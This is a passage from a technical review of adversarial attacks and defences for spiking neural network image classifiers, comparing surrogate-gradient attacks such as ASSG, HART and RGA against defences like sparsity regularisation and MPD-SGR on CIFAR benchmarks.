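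Another approach is certified training, which uses provable bounds on the effect of a perturbation, so a weak attack can't make the network look more robust than it is. *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (Liang et al., 2022) adapted this approach to spiking neurons and reduced attack error by up to 37.7%, with a 3.7% loss in clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues still consider certified training hard to apply to spiking networks.

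### The case for sparse gradients

Liu and colleagues noticed that a spiking VGG-11 coped well with large random perturbations but failed under much smaller adversarial ones. They set out to narrow this gap. Let $g$ be the gradient of the true label's probability with respect to the pixels. For a small enough budget, the network is roughly linear, and a change $\delta$ moves the probability by $g \cdot \delta$. An attacker who moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction achieves $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Uniform random noise of the same size gives an expected squared change of only $\varepsilon^2\|g\|_2^2/3$, because its effects mostly cancel. The ratio of the two squared changes is

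$$\frac{\rho_{\text{adv}}}{\rho_{\text{rand}}} = \frac{3\,\|g\|_1^2}{\|g\|_2^2}, \qquad 3 \;\le\; \frac{\rho_{\text{adv}}}{\rho_{\text{rand}}} \;\le\; 3\,\|g\|_0$$

where $\|g\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the squared change can be up to 9,216 times larger in the worst case than under random noise, which makes the change itself about 96 times larger. With only 100 non-zero entries, the limit on the squared ratio falls to 300.

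The argument has two weaknesses. First, a small ratio doesn't make a network robust, because multiplying the gradient by ten leaves the ratio unchanged but makes both vulnerabilities a hundred times larger. Second, the theorem treats the surrogate gradient as the network's true derivative, although the two differ.

The penalty that Liu and colleagues actually train with is on firmer ground than the theorem. Counting non-zero entries is intractable as a training target, so they penalise $\|g\|_1$ instead. Differentiating the gradient itself made spiking networks untrainable, so they estimate the norm from two runs of the network:

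$$\|g\|_1 \approx \frac{\left|\,p(x + h\,\mathrm{sign}(g)) - p(x)\,\right|}{h}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the true label and $h$ is a small step. This norm can shrink without any entry becoming zero, so the penalty doesn't necessarily produce sparsity. But the norm determines how far an attacker can move the probability, which is what a defence should reduce. Both runs use real spikes, so the penalty measures a real change in the output, although only in the direction given by the surrogate gradient.

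The table gives accuracy in per cent for WRN-16 on CIFAR-10, with eight time steps and the same combined attack as before.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoPGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.9 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 91.0 | 33.5 | 14.6 | 9.1 |
| Sparsity regularisation | 86.6 | 34.8 | 11.7 | 8.3 |
| Both | 85.6 | 48.5 | 36.7 | 29.0 |

The combination works much better than either part alone, but it lowers clean accuracy by 8 points. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy falls by 14 points, from 74.6% to 60.4%, and accuracy under AutoPGD is 13.3%.

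Liu and colleagues describe the ideal outcome as an image trapped in a local minimum, where gradient-based methods can't find adversarial examples. That description also fits gradient masking. Their test with random noise is some evidence of a real effect, since noise doesn't depend on gradients, but noise is much easier to resist than an attacker. With noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, sparsity regularisation alone raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.5% to 86.3%.

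### Sparse gradients without a defence

Luu and Luu (2026), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, found that some spiking networks have sparse gradients even without a defense. Their undefended SEW-ResNet50, a deep spiking network with shortcut connections, kept 40.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD, compared with the 22.7% published for SNN-RAT, but its clean accuracy was only 73.3%. On CIFAR-100, it was more accurate than SNN-RAT under attack (16.0% versus 11.3%) but much less accurate on clean images (38.9% versus 69.3%).

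They attribute the low clean accuracy to zeros in the gradient computation. The gradients for the pixels and for the first layer's weights share almost the whole chain of derivatives, so a zero in that chain blocks training as well as the attack.

To test the role of sparsity, Luu and Luu replaced max pooling with average pooling. Both operations shrink a layer by summarising small windows of values as single values. Max pooling keeps the largest value and sends the whole gradient back to it, leaving zeros elsewhere, while average pooling spreads the gradient evenly. In SEW-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the swap lowered accuracy under PGD from 34.3% to 25.7% and raised clean accuracy from 73.8% to 75.8%. Accuracy under FGSM barely changed. On CIFAR-100, it rose slightly for two of the three networks, though Luu and Luu list these rises as falls.

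This experiment can't distinguish robustness from gradient masking. The zero gradients from max pooling are correct, because slightly changing one of the smaller values in a window doesn't change the maximum. Changing the pooling therefore changes what the network computes as well as the gradient. Attacking both versions with the same transferred images would have helped, but Luu and Luu used only white-box FGSM and PGD.

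The input coding is another reason for doubt. These networks use phase coding, which represents a pixel's brightness in binary and presents one digit per time step. Each digit jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful derivative, and Luu and Luu don't explain how their attack handles this. They checked that the gradients had a stable size, but such gradients can still point in the wrong direction. They acknowledge that obfuscated gradients may have influenced the results.

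### Neurons near the threshold

Two further defences try to keep membrane potentials away from the firing threshold. The idea is that neurons close to the threshold are vulnerable because their output flips easily and they carry the largest surrogate gradients.

With random noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the membrane potential, a neuron 0.02 below the threshold crosses it 42% of the time, and one 0.46 below crosses it about twice in a million. Between these two distances, the arctangent surrogate gradient with $\alpha = 2$ falls from almost 1 to 0.32. Moving a neuron away from the threshold therefore makes it more stable and weakens the gradient that the attacker follows.

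A gradient near zero is correct for a neuron that no allowed perturbation could flip, but misleading for one that is fairly far from the threshold and still within the attacker's reach. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, a budget of 8/255 could move a neuron's input by 0.16, enough to flip a neuron 0.15 below the threshold. The surrogate derivative of that neuron is 82% of its peak with $\alpha = 2$ but 4% with $\alpha = 20$, so an attacker using the sharper surrogate would almost ignore a neuron that the attack could flip.

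Greater distance from the threshold also doesn't necessarily make a network more robust. Suppose training doubled both the distance of every potential from the threshold and the effect of every input change on the potentials. Each image would produce the same spikes as before, with or without an attack, so the network would be no more robust. But fewer potentials would fall in the range where the surrogate gradient is large, as if the attacker had chosen a sharper surrogate.

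*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* introduces Threshold Guarding Optimization (TGO), which has two parts. The first penalizes every membrane potential within a set margin of the firing threshold, and the penalty grows stronger as training proceeds. The second adds Gaussian noise to the potentials, so that a small change in potential slightly shifts a neuron's probability of firing instead of switching whether it fires.

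Without adversarial training, TGO raised WRN-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM from 14.1% to 51.4% but lowered its clean accuracy from 93.3% to 88.8%. PGD reduced the defended network's accuracy to 11.7% in seven steps and 0.5% in 40, so nearly every image still had an adversarial example that took longer to find. Combining TGO with SNN-RAT's training gave 54.6% accuracy after seven steps and 33.1% after 40, compared with 23.9% and 14.2% for SNN-RAT alone. Accuracy fell by 5 points between steps 20 and 40, so a longer attack would probably have lowered it further.

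The most informative experiment tests the two parts separately, here on VGG-11 and CIFAR-100 with SNN-RAT's training (accuracy in per cent):

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNN-RAT | 67.8 | 20.9 | 6.9 |
| With threshold penalty | 61.4 | 26.2 | 6.2 |
| With noisy neurons | 68.1 | 25.2 | 9.1 |
| With both | 63.3 | 33.8 | 9.3 |

The threshold penalty alone lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points and gave no protection against 40-step PGD. It helped only against FGSM, which uses a single gradient, taken at the original image. Gradient masking would produce this pattern. Almost all of the gain against PGD came from the noise, which is a common source of gradient masking. These results give little support to the claim that neurons near the threshold are the main weakness.

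To deal with the noise, the TGO tests also included attacks that averaged the gradient over only three random draws. With this averaging, TGO with adversarial training kept 21.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under seven steps of a multi-target PGD attack, compared with 16.9% for sparsity regularisation. After 40 steps, the figures were 7.4% and 7.3%.

### MPD-SGR and its checklist

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, penalise the share of potentials that fall where the surrogate gradient is non-zero. They treat the distances from the threshold as normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a surrogate that reaches a distance $w$ on either side of the threshold, the share is

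$$\Omega = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu + w}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - w}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\mu = 0$ and $w = 1$, raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 2 reduces the share from 68% to 38%. This is the doubling from the thought experiment above, which needn't change a single spike. In the layers that Jiang and colleagues plotted, training did increase the standard deviation, while also lowering the mean.

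MPD-SGR reduces clean accuracy the least of these defences. Without adversarial training, it raised the accuracy of VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD from 0.9% to 20.6% and lowered clean accuracy by one or two points. With adversarial training, it reached 33.4% under attack, compared with 23.0% for SNN-RAT, and its clean accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 91.4%. MPD-SGR also helped against random noise, so some of the added stability is real. On CIFAR-100 with Gaussian noise, accuracy was 53.0% with MPD-SGR and 24.7% with weight regularisation alone.

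The accuracies under attack are less certain because they depend heavily on which gradient the attack uses. On CIFAR-100 with eight time steps, the network with MPD-SGR kept 34.5% accuracy when FGSM used the surrogate gradient and 21.3% when it used a gradient computed from firing rates. Without MPD-SGR, the network kept 10.1% and 8.5%. With four time steps, the surrogate gradient produced the stronger attack, so neither gradient reliably shows how robust the defended network is.

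Jiang and colleagues argue that their defence doesn't mask gradients, and report that it passes all five tests on a checklist of warning signs:

1. **One-step attacks should not beat iterative ones.** FGSM did less damage than PGD. But a badly wrong gradient can pass this test. Even the conversion-based attack that Ding and colleagues found so weak did more damage with PGD than with FGSM, leaving 37.3% accuracy instead of 54.3%.
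2. **Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones.** The black-box attack was a transfer from an undefended spiking network with the same architecture. Transfer attacks are usually weaker anyway, so this test is easy to pass.
3. **A larger budget should do more damage.** It did, but it would also do so with a gradient that is only partly wrong.
4. **An unlimited budget should succeed almost every time.** Accuracy fell to 10%, which is the level of random guessing. An attacker who can replace the whole image should reach 0%.
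5. **Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** Jiang and colleagues didn't run this test. They reasoned that it could fail only if gradient attacks found no adversarial examples. But the test concerns the images on which those attacks failed, about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test set without adversarial training.

An attack that passes the checklist isn't completely broken, but its surrogate may still be too narrow for potentials that training has spread out. Attacking the same network with surrogates of several widths, as Liu and colleagues did with their network, would test this more directly.

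### Robustness across time steps

The Robust Temporal self-Ensemble (RTE) leaves the potentials alone and works on the output. Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Boosting the Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off of SNNs by Robust Temporal Self-Ensemble* (2026), treat the output at each time step as the prediction of a separate sub-network, with the final answer as their average. If the same perturbation fools every step, averaging doesn't help. In each round of training, RTE therefore picks one step at random, crafts an adversarial example against it, and penalises the change that this example causes in the predictions at all steps:

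$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathrm{KL}[\,p_t(x)\,\|\,y\,] + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}[\,p_t(x)\,\|\,p_t(x'_m)\,]\Big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the prediction at step $t$, $x'_m$ is the example crafted against step $m$, and KL measures the difference between two probability distributions. The first term rewards correct answers, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second.

The tests included Square, a black-box attack that tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that work. It uses no gradient, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 for a 19-layer SEW-ResNet with four time steps. TRADES is an older method that also penalises changes in prediction, but only in the network's final output. The AutoPGD column gives the lower accuracy from two versions of the attack.

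| Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoPGD, 50 steps | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 79.0 | 41.9 | 26.9 | 32.7 |
| With sparsity regularisation | 78.6 | 50.8 | 41.2 | 49.4 |
| TRADES | 81.8 | 45.4 | 34.7 | 46.5 |
| RTE | 81.9 | 46.3 | 36.4 | 47.1 |
| RTE with sparsity regularisation | 80.9 | 47.7 | 40.3 | 52.8 |

Treating time steps separately, as RTE does, adds little on CIFAR-10, where RTE is 1.7 points better than TRADES under AutoPGD. On CIFAR-100, RTE's advantage is mainly in clean accuracy, which is 59.5% compared with 57.0% for TRADES. Clean accuracy is low throughout because these networks trained on perturbations of the full 8/255. Liu and colleagues trained at 2/255, and their adversarially trained WRN-16 had a clean accuracy of 91.0%.

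Square lowered the accuracy of the network with plain adversarial training more than 50-step PGD did, even though PGD had full access to the weights. Wang and colleagues take such results as a sign of obfuscated gradients. Adding sparsity regularisation to adversarial training raised accuracy under Square by nearly 17 points. This is the best evidence that one of these defences works, because hiding the gradient can't explain the gain.

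## Stronger gradient attacks and the re-evaluation of 2026

Many of the white-box results so far come from attacks that reuse the surrogate gradient from training. A surrogate is good enough for training if it lowers the loss over many thousands of weight updates. An attacker has one image, a small perturbation budget and perhaps ten steps, so errors in the gradient matter more. Since 2022, several groups have designed gradients specifically for attacks. In a paper presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, Wang and colleagues used a new one to re-evaluate adversarially trained spiking networks.

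### One network, seven surrogates

In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) ran AutoPGD on the same networks with seven surrogates, changing only the function used on the backward pass. The table gives attack success rates for a spiking VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, measured on 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly.

| Surrogate | Attack success (%) |
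|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.6 |
| Gaussian | 90.6 |
| Piecewise linear | 89.9 |
| Sigmoid | 78.8 |
| Rectangle | 75.1 |
| Piecewise exponential | 19.6 |
| Fast sigmoid | 17.4 |

An evaluator who picked the fast sigmoid would have counted 83% of these images as safe. The function is probably too wide. In the form that Xu and colleagues give, it still has 40% of its peak value at a distance of 1 from the threshold, compared with 9% for the arctangent, so it gives a lot of weight to neurons that a small perturbation can't flip.

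No surrogate was best in every case. The piecewise exponential did badly here but was the strongest on ImageNet, and the fast sigmoid reached 83.5% on a converted VGG-16. The choice of surrogate also mattered for adversarially trained networks. On a CIFAR-100 network trained with HIRE-SNN, AutoPGD succeeded on 26.2% of images with the worst surrogate and 95.9% with the best. For a network trained on extra images from a diffusion model, the success rate ranged from 34.1% to 56.0%, and five of the seven surrogates came within two points of the best. That network's clean accuracy was only 66.8%.

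An attacker who doesn't know which surrogate will work can try many. Özdenizci and Legenstein built an ensemble attack from piecewise linear, exponential and rectangular surrogates of several widths or steepnesses, plus three other approximations, including the conversion-based one. They counted the attack as successful on an image if any version fooled the network. On CIFAR-10, SNN-RAT's VGG-11 had 21.2% accuracy under seven-step PGD with the training surrogate and 13.5% under the ensemble. A stronger ensemble attack, which targeted each wrong class in turn, reduced accuracy to 7.7%.

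### Gradients through firing rates

Another approach is to differentiate through firing rates instead of individual spikes. Ding and colleagues did this with backward pass through rate (BPTR), which treats a layer's average firing rate as a function of its average input, so the gradient doesn't have to pass back through the time steps.

Bu and colleagues tested whether firing rates carry most of the information by randomly shuffling the order of each neuron's output spikes. In a VGG-11 with a decay of 0.9, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. Even on CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of the dataset, it fell only from 77.0% to 75.4%.

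Their Rate Gradient Approximation (RGA) attack uses the curve that relates a neuron's firing rate $r$ to a constant input $I$. A leaky neuron doesn't fire at all until the input exceeds $(1-\beta)\theta$, and the slope of the curve is infinite at that point. RGA replaces the curve with two straight lines:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial I} \approx \begin{cases} \gamma & \text{if } 0 \le I \le (1-\beta)\theta \\[4pt] \dfrac{1-\gamma\theta(1-\beta)}{(\kappa-1+\beta)\,\theta} & \text{if } (1-\beta)\theta < I \le \kappa\theta \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

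Bu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.2 and $\kappa$ to 2. The neuron in the first table of the report has a decay of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.9. With these values, the slope is 0.2 for inputs up to 0.45 and 0.67 for inputs from 0.45 to 1.8. At an input of 0.44, the neuron does not fire and its true slope is zero, but raising the input by slightly more than 0.01 would make it fire. The slope of 0.2 lets the attacker take this neuron into account.

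RGA helped most with one-step attacks. On a spiking ResNet-17, the success rate of FGSM rose from 84.2% with the surrogate gradient to 92.9% with RGA, while PGD was already at 99.9%. On the Poisson-coded VGG-11, PGD had done worse than FGSM, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. RGA raised both success rates, but PGD was still slightly behind, at 57.1% against 58.0%.

### Combining rate and timing

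Neurons that receive the same average input can fire at different rates if their input spikes arrive in a different order. *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks Through Combining Rate and Temporal Information* (Hao, Bu and colleagues, 2024) shows this for neurons whose average input is half the threshold. A slope based only on rates averages over such cases.

Their attack, HART, keeps the potentials at each time step but simplifies the backward pass. It cuts the links that carry the gradient from one time step to the previous one, then averages what remains:

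$$\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial U}\right] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial L}{\partial S[t]}\; g(U[t]-\theta), \qquad g(x) = \frac{\max(w - |x|,\, 0)}{w^2}$$

Every time step of the layer below receives this same average. The width $w$ sets the balance between rate and timing. A wide surrogate gives similar gradients to neurons with the same average input, as in a rate-based attack, while a narrow one responds to the exact potential at each step. Hao and colleagues search for the best width for each network.

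Undefended networks are too easy to attack for a useful comparison of gradient methods. On a VGG-11 trained without a defence, PGD succeeded on more than 99% of CIFAR-10 images with each of four methods. On a robustly trained version, it succeeded on 61.5% with BPTR, 78.6% with the training surrogate, 74.4% with RGA and 83.5% with HART. RGA was weaker than the training surrogate on the defended network, although it had seemed stronger on undefended ones.

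### Fitting the surrogate to the potentials

Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, start from a practical problem. A network doesn't need its surrogate to classify images, so an attacker with a copy of all the weights may still not know which surrogate its designers used. Their potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG) takes its width from the network itself:

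$$g(U) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\left(-\frac{(U-\theta-\sigma/2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the membrane potentials, so widely spread potentials get a wide surrogate. The formula is derived from the probability that a random change of typical size would carry a potential across the threshold. Lun and colleagues added the shift of $\sigma/2$ because most potentials lie below the threshold, and neurons on that side would otherwise dominate the gradient.

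Their tests also show that the training surrogate is a poor default for an attack. They trained a ResNet-18 with a rectangular surrogate of width 1 and attacked it using FGSM at 8/255. The attack succeeded on 52.4% of images with the same surrogate, 27.2% with a rectangle half as wide, 68.6% with an arctangent and 79.6% with PDSG.

On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, PGD succeeded on 28.2% of images with the training surrogate, 46.5% with RGA, 59.6% with HART and 62.2% with PDSG. RGA did better than the training surrogate here but worse in the tests of Hao and colleagues. The training surrogate is whatever function each group trained with, so this baseline varies between groups, and a new attack can look better only because the baseline function was badly shaped.

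### Accuracy against vanishing

A surrogate that is too wide passes gradients through neurons that can't flip, and one that is too narrow passes almost nothing through neurons that can. Wang and colleagues describe this trade-off with a single number. For a symmetric surrogate $g$ with a total area of 1, they define the degree of gradient vanishing at distance $x$ from the threshold as

$$G(x) = \int_{-x}^{x} g(t)\,dt$$

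$G$ is the share of the surrogate's area that lies within distance $x$ of the threshold. When $G$ is close to 1, little of that area is left for neurons further from the threshold. The true derivative of a spike has all its area at the threshold, so its $G$ is 1 at every distance.

For the arctangent surrogate, the integral is

$$G(x) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\pi\alpha x}{2}\right)$$

$G$ also measures the surrogate's accuracy. Following a surrogate gradient amounts to replacing the hard step with a smooth one whose derivative is $g$. A neuron at distance $x$ below the threshold outputs 0, but its smooth version outputs $(1-G(x))/2$. The table shows how sharpness affects a neuron 0.5 below the threshold.

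| | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 6.1$ | $\alpha = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of vanishing $G$ | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Surrogate derivative | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Output of the smooth neuron (true value 0) | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Raising $\alpha$ from 2 to 20 cuts the output error from 0.18 to 0.02, but it also cuts the gradient from 0.29 to 0.04. Gradients pass through many layers, and multiplying by 0.04 at each one would quickly shrink them to almost zero.

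### A sharpness for every neuron

Because $G$ depends on the product of sharpness and distance, no single $\alpha$ suits a whole network. The Adaptive Sharpness Surrogate Gradient (ASSG) of Wang and colleagues sets a target $A$ for the degree of vanishing and computes the sharpness each neuron needs.

The calculation relies on the shape of $G$, which rises more and more slowly with distance. For any such curve, the average of $G$ over many distances can't exceed $G$ at the average distance, a result known as Jensen's inequality. If $\alpha$ makes $G$ equal to $A$ at the average distance $\bar{u}$, the average degree of vanishing is therefore at most $A$. For the arctangent, Wang and colleagues obtain

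$$\alpha = \frac{\omega}{\bar{u}}, \qquad \omega = \frac{2}{\pi}\tan\left(\frac{\pi A}{2}\right)$$

With $A = 0.87$, $\omega$ is about 3.07. A neuron whose average distance from the threshold is 0.5 gets a sharpness of 6.1, and one with an average distance of 0.05 gets 61.

The distances change as the attack alters the image, so ASSG tracks them with moving averages. At attack step $k$, with $u_k$ the potential minus the threshold, it updates

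$$M_k = 0.9\,M_{k-1} + 0.1\,|u_k|$$

$$D_k = 0.9\,D_{k-1} + 0.1\,\big|\,|u_k| - M_k\,\big|$$

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\omega}{M_k + 1.5\,D_k}$$

$M$ estimates the average distance and $D$ how much it varies. The term with $D$ makes the surrogate somewhat wider for neurons whose distance fluctuates. With $M = 0.5$ and $D = 0.1$, for example, the sharpness is 4.7 instead of 6.1. ASSG keeps separate values for each neuron, time step and image, whereas PDSG uses statistics from a whole batch of images.

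The theory limits how much the gradient vanishes, but it doesn't prove that the gradient points towards an adversarial example. It also doesn't give the best value of $A$, which Wang and colleagues found by trying values from 0.82 to 0.90 on each network. An attacker can do the same, but this tuning gives ASSG some advantage over RGA and PDSG, which ran with the settings from their original papers.

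### The SA-PGD update

Wang and colleagues found that PGD and AutoPGD had not fully converged after hundreds of steps, even with ASSG. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel with a tiny, unreliable gradient moves as far as one with a large, steady gradient. Their replacement, Stable Adaptive PGD (SA-PGD), works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $g_k$ of the loss with respect to the pixels, using ASSG on the backward pass.
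2. Add it to a running sum, the momentum: $m_k = 0.5\,m_{k-1} + g_k / \|g_k\|_1$.
3. Keep a similar sum of squared gradients, which ignores their signs: $v_k = 0.8\,v_{k-1} + g_k^2 / \|g_k^2\|_1$.
4. Divide one by the other, multiply by the step size $\eta_k$, and limit the result for each pixel: $t_k = \mathrm{clip}\big(\eta_k\, m_k / (\sqrt{v_k} + \xi),\, -\eta_k,\, \eta_k\big)$, where $\xi$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
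5. Move the image and return it to the allowed range: $x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon(x_k + t_k)$.

The step size follows AutoPGD's schedule, which reduces it when progress stalls. Suppose two pixels have normalised gradients of the same constant size, but one keeps its sign and the other flips at every step. Their sums of squared gradients are equal, but the steady pixel's momentum settles at three times the size of the other's, so it moves three times as far per step before clipping.

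The limit in step 4 matters in long attacks. A version of the attack without it, modelled on the Adam optimiser used in training, beat AutoPGD at low step counts but fell behind as the number of steps grew.

### The re-evaluation

Wang and colleagues tested a 19-layer SEW-ResNet with four time steps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a VGG-9 with eight time steps on CIFAR10-DVS. They trained each network in four ways: with plain adversarial training (AT), with SNN-RAT's weight regularisation (RAT), with sparsity regularisation (AT+SR) and with TRADES. Training used five-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, and the attacks used 100 steps with the same budget.

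The table gives attack success in per cent. Every column uses SA-PGD, so the attacks differ only in their gradient.

| Network | Clean accuracy | BPTR | RGA | PDSG | HART | Training surrogate | ASSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | | |
| AT | 78.7 | 66.9 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 | 88.4 |
| RAT | 80.0 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 75.7 | 71.0 | 86.4 |
| AT+SR | 77.9 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 55.4 | 67.7 | 60.4 | 77.0 |
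| TRADES | 81.1 | 60.0 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 72.5 | 66.2 | 79.6 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | | | |
| AT | 51.9 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 84.0 | 90.8 | 88.3 | 93.2 |
| RAT | 55.4 | 76.9 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 89.6 |
| AT+SR | 52.1 | 76.9 | 78.2 | 78.4 | 85.8 | 82.7 | 87.7 |
| TRADES | 57.1 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 84.2 | 89.2 |
| **CIFAR10-DVS** | | | | | | | |
| AT | 79.7 | 32.0 | 31.9 | 33.1 | 34.8 | 35.4 | 49.1 |
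| RAT | 82.5 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.8 | 33.2 | 34.3 | 44.6 |
| AT+SR | 79.4 | 31.2 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 43.6 |
| TRADES | 76.6 | 31.3 | 28.8 | 32.0 | 33.6 | 33.9 | 36.8 |

ASSG was the strongest in every row. RGA and PDSG were always weaker than the training surrogate, although their designers had found them stronger. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the short attacks in the earlier papers, where a gradient that raises the loss quickly at first can look better than it is. The loss curves on CIFAR-10 support this explanation, since the training surrogate and HART were ahead of ASSG in the early steps and fell behind later. The shape of the baseline surrogate probably also contributed.

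On CIFAR10-DVS, the four networks looked equally robust to attacks that used the training surrogate, which succeeded between 33.9% and 35.6% of the time. With ASSG, the success rate ranged from 36.8% against the network trained with TRADES to 49.1% against the one trained with plain adversarial training. A weak attack can therefore hide differences between defences as well as overstate how well they work.

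Sparsity regularisation kept most of its advantage over plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It lowered attack success by 14.7 points under the old gradient and by 11.4 points under ASSG. The advantage of SNN-RAT's regularisation fell from 4.1 points to 2.0.

Searching for a better fixed sharpness gives a good part of the gain, and adapting the sharpness gives more. On the CIFAR-10 network with plain adversarial training, the attack succeeded on 75.1% of images with the triangular surrogate used in training. Searching for the best single width for the triangle raised this to 81.1%, and adapting the width with ASSG raised it to 89.5%. With an arctangent surrogate, the best fixed sharpness reached 84.0% and ASSG reached 88.4%.

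SA-PGD depends on a good gradient. On this network, switching from AutoPGD to SA-PGD raised the attack success rate from 84.1% to 88.4% with ASSG, but with the training surrogate the rate fell from 75.4% to 75.1%.

### Other neurons and input codings

The gap was largest for the parallel spiking neuron (PSN), which has no reset and learns a separate threshold for each time step. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 PSN network, HART succeeded on 43.4% of images, the training surrogate on 78.6% and ASSG on 98.6%. HART's design assumes a particular kind of neuron, and an evaluator using only HART would have ranked this almost defenceless network as the most robust of the CIFAR-10 networks. ASSG needs only the distance between potential and threshold, so it works with any neuron that has a threshold.

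The gap also grew with network depth. For a 43-layer SEW-ResNet on CIFAR-10, attack success rose from 71.8% with the training surrogate to 91.4% with ASSG. This is consistent with gradient errors building up from layer to layer.

Poisson coding was the exception, with HART succeeding on only 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images and ASSG on 62.8%, compared with 88.4% for ASSG with direct coding. Clean accuracy was also lower, at 71.8%. Wang and colleagues averaged each gradient over ten random draws and ran only 50 steps. The noise may protect the network, or the attack may still be too weak to overcome it.

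### How much robustness remains

Converting these success rates into accuracies requires knowing whether they cover all test images or only those the network classified correctly before the attack. Wang and colleagues don't specify this, but the rates probably cover all images. Every rate for CIFAR10-DVS is a multiple of 0.1%, as expected if it was calculated over 1,000 images, but not if it was calculated over the 797 that a network with 79.7% accuracy classifies correctly. The RTE tests on similar CIFAR-10 networks also support this reading. Subtracting Wang and colleagues' success rates for AutoPGD with the training surrogate from 100% gives accuracies within 2.5 points of those measured under AutoPGD in the RTE tests.

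On this reading, the CIFAR-10 networks keep the following accuracies (in per cent):

| Network | AutoPGD, training surrogate | SA-PGD, ASSG |
|---|---|---|
| AT | 24.6 | 11.6 |
| RAT | 29.2 | 13.6 |
| AT+SR | 39.2 | 23.0 |
| TRADES | 33.7 | 20.4 |

The stronger attack removes between two fifths and just over half of the apparent robustness. On CIFAR-100, 7% to 12% remains. On CIFAR10-DVS, the networks keep 51% to 63%, but a budget of 8/255 may not be comparable between frames built from events and photographs. If the rates counted only correctly classified images, the CIFAR-10 networks would keep less, 9% to 18%.

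These accuracies are upper limits. With ASSG, the loss was still rising after 400 steps and began to level off only near 1,000. Giving more weight to the variation term $D$ also raised the attack's success rate on the network with plain adversarial training, from 88.4% to 89.3%. Wang and colleagues leave the reason for future work. They also didn't test the ensemble attack, which counts an image as fooled if any of the six gradients succeeds and so could only lower the accuracies. ASSG is slower than the training surrogate but still practical. On one graphics processor, 100 steps of SA-PGD on 256 images took 15.4 seconds with ASSG and 11.3 seconds with the training surrogate.

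### Do black-box attacks agree?

Wang and colleagues report no black-box attack, though one would have been a useful check on their gradients. Their results are consistent with those on other spiking networks, where good white-box attacks do more damage than black-box ones. Özdenizci and Legenstein found that SNN-RAT's CIFAR-10 network kept 46.3% accuracy after 5,000 queries with the gradient-free Square attack and 7.7% under their strongest white-box ensemble. Transfer attacks also succeeded less often than the ensemble.

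In the RTE tests, Square lowered the accuracy of the network with plain adversarial training to 32.7%, further than 50-step PGD did, which was a warning sign of gradient masking. ASSG lowers accuracy to 11.6% on a similar network. This removes the warning sign but doesn't prove that the new gradient is correct, because Square is a fairly weak attack.

Square is more useful for comparing spiking with non-spiking networks, since it runs identically on both. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) converted an adversarially trained VGG-16 with 90% of its connections removed into a spiking network, then fine-tuned it. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the non-spiking network was ahead after 500 queries, with 61.1% accuracy against 52.3%, but the spiking network was ahead after 5,000, with 36.3% against 32.7%. This small advantage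 may be real, or random search may get less useful feedback from a network whose output often doesn't change when the input changes slightly.

The same work supports using several gradients. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, RGA at 4/255 reduced the accuracy of a spiking VGG-11 to 15.7%. PGD with an ensemble of surrogates reduced it to 9.2%, and even one-step FGSM with the ensemble reduced it to 14.7%.

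### Consequences for adversarial training

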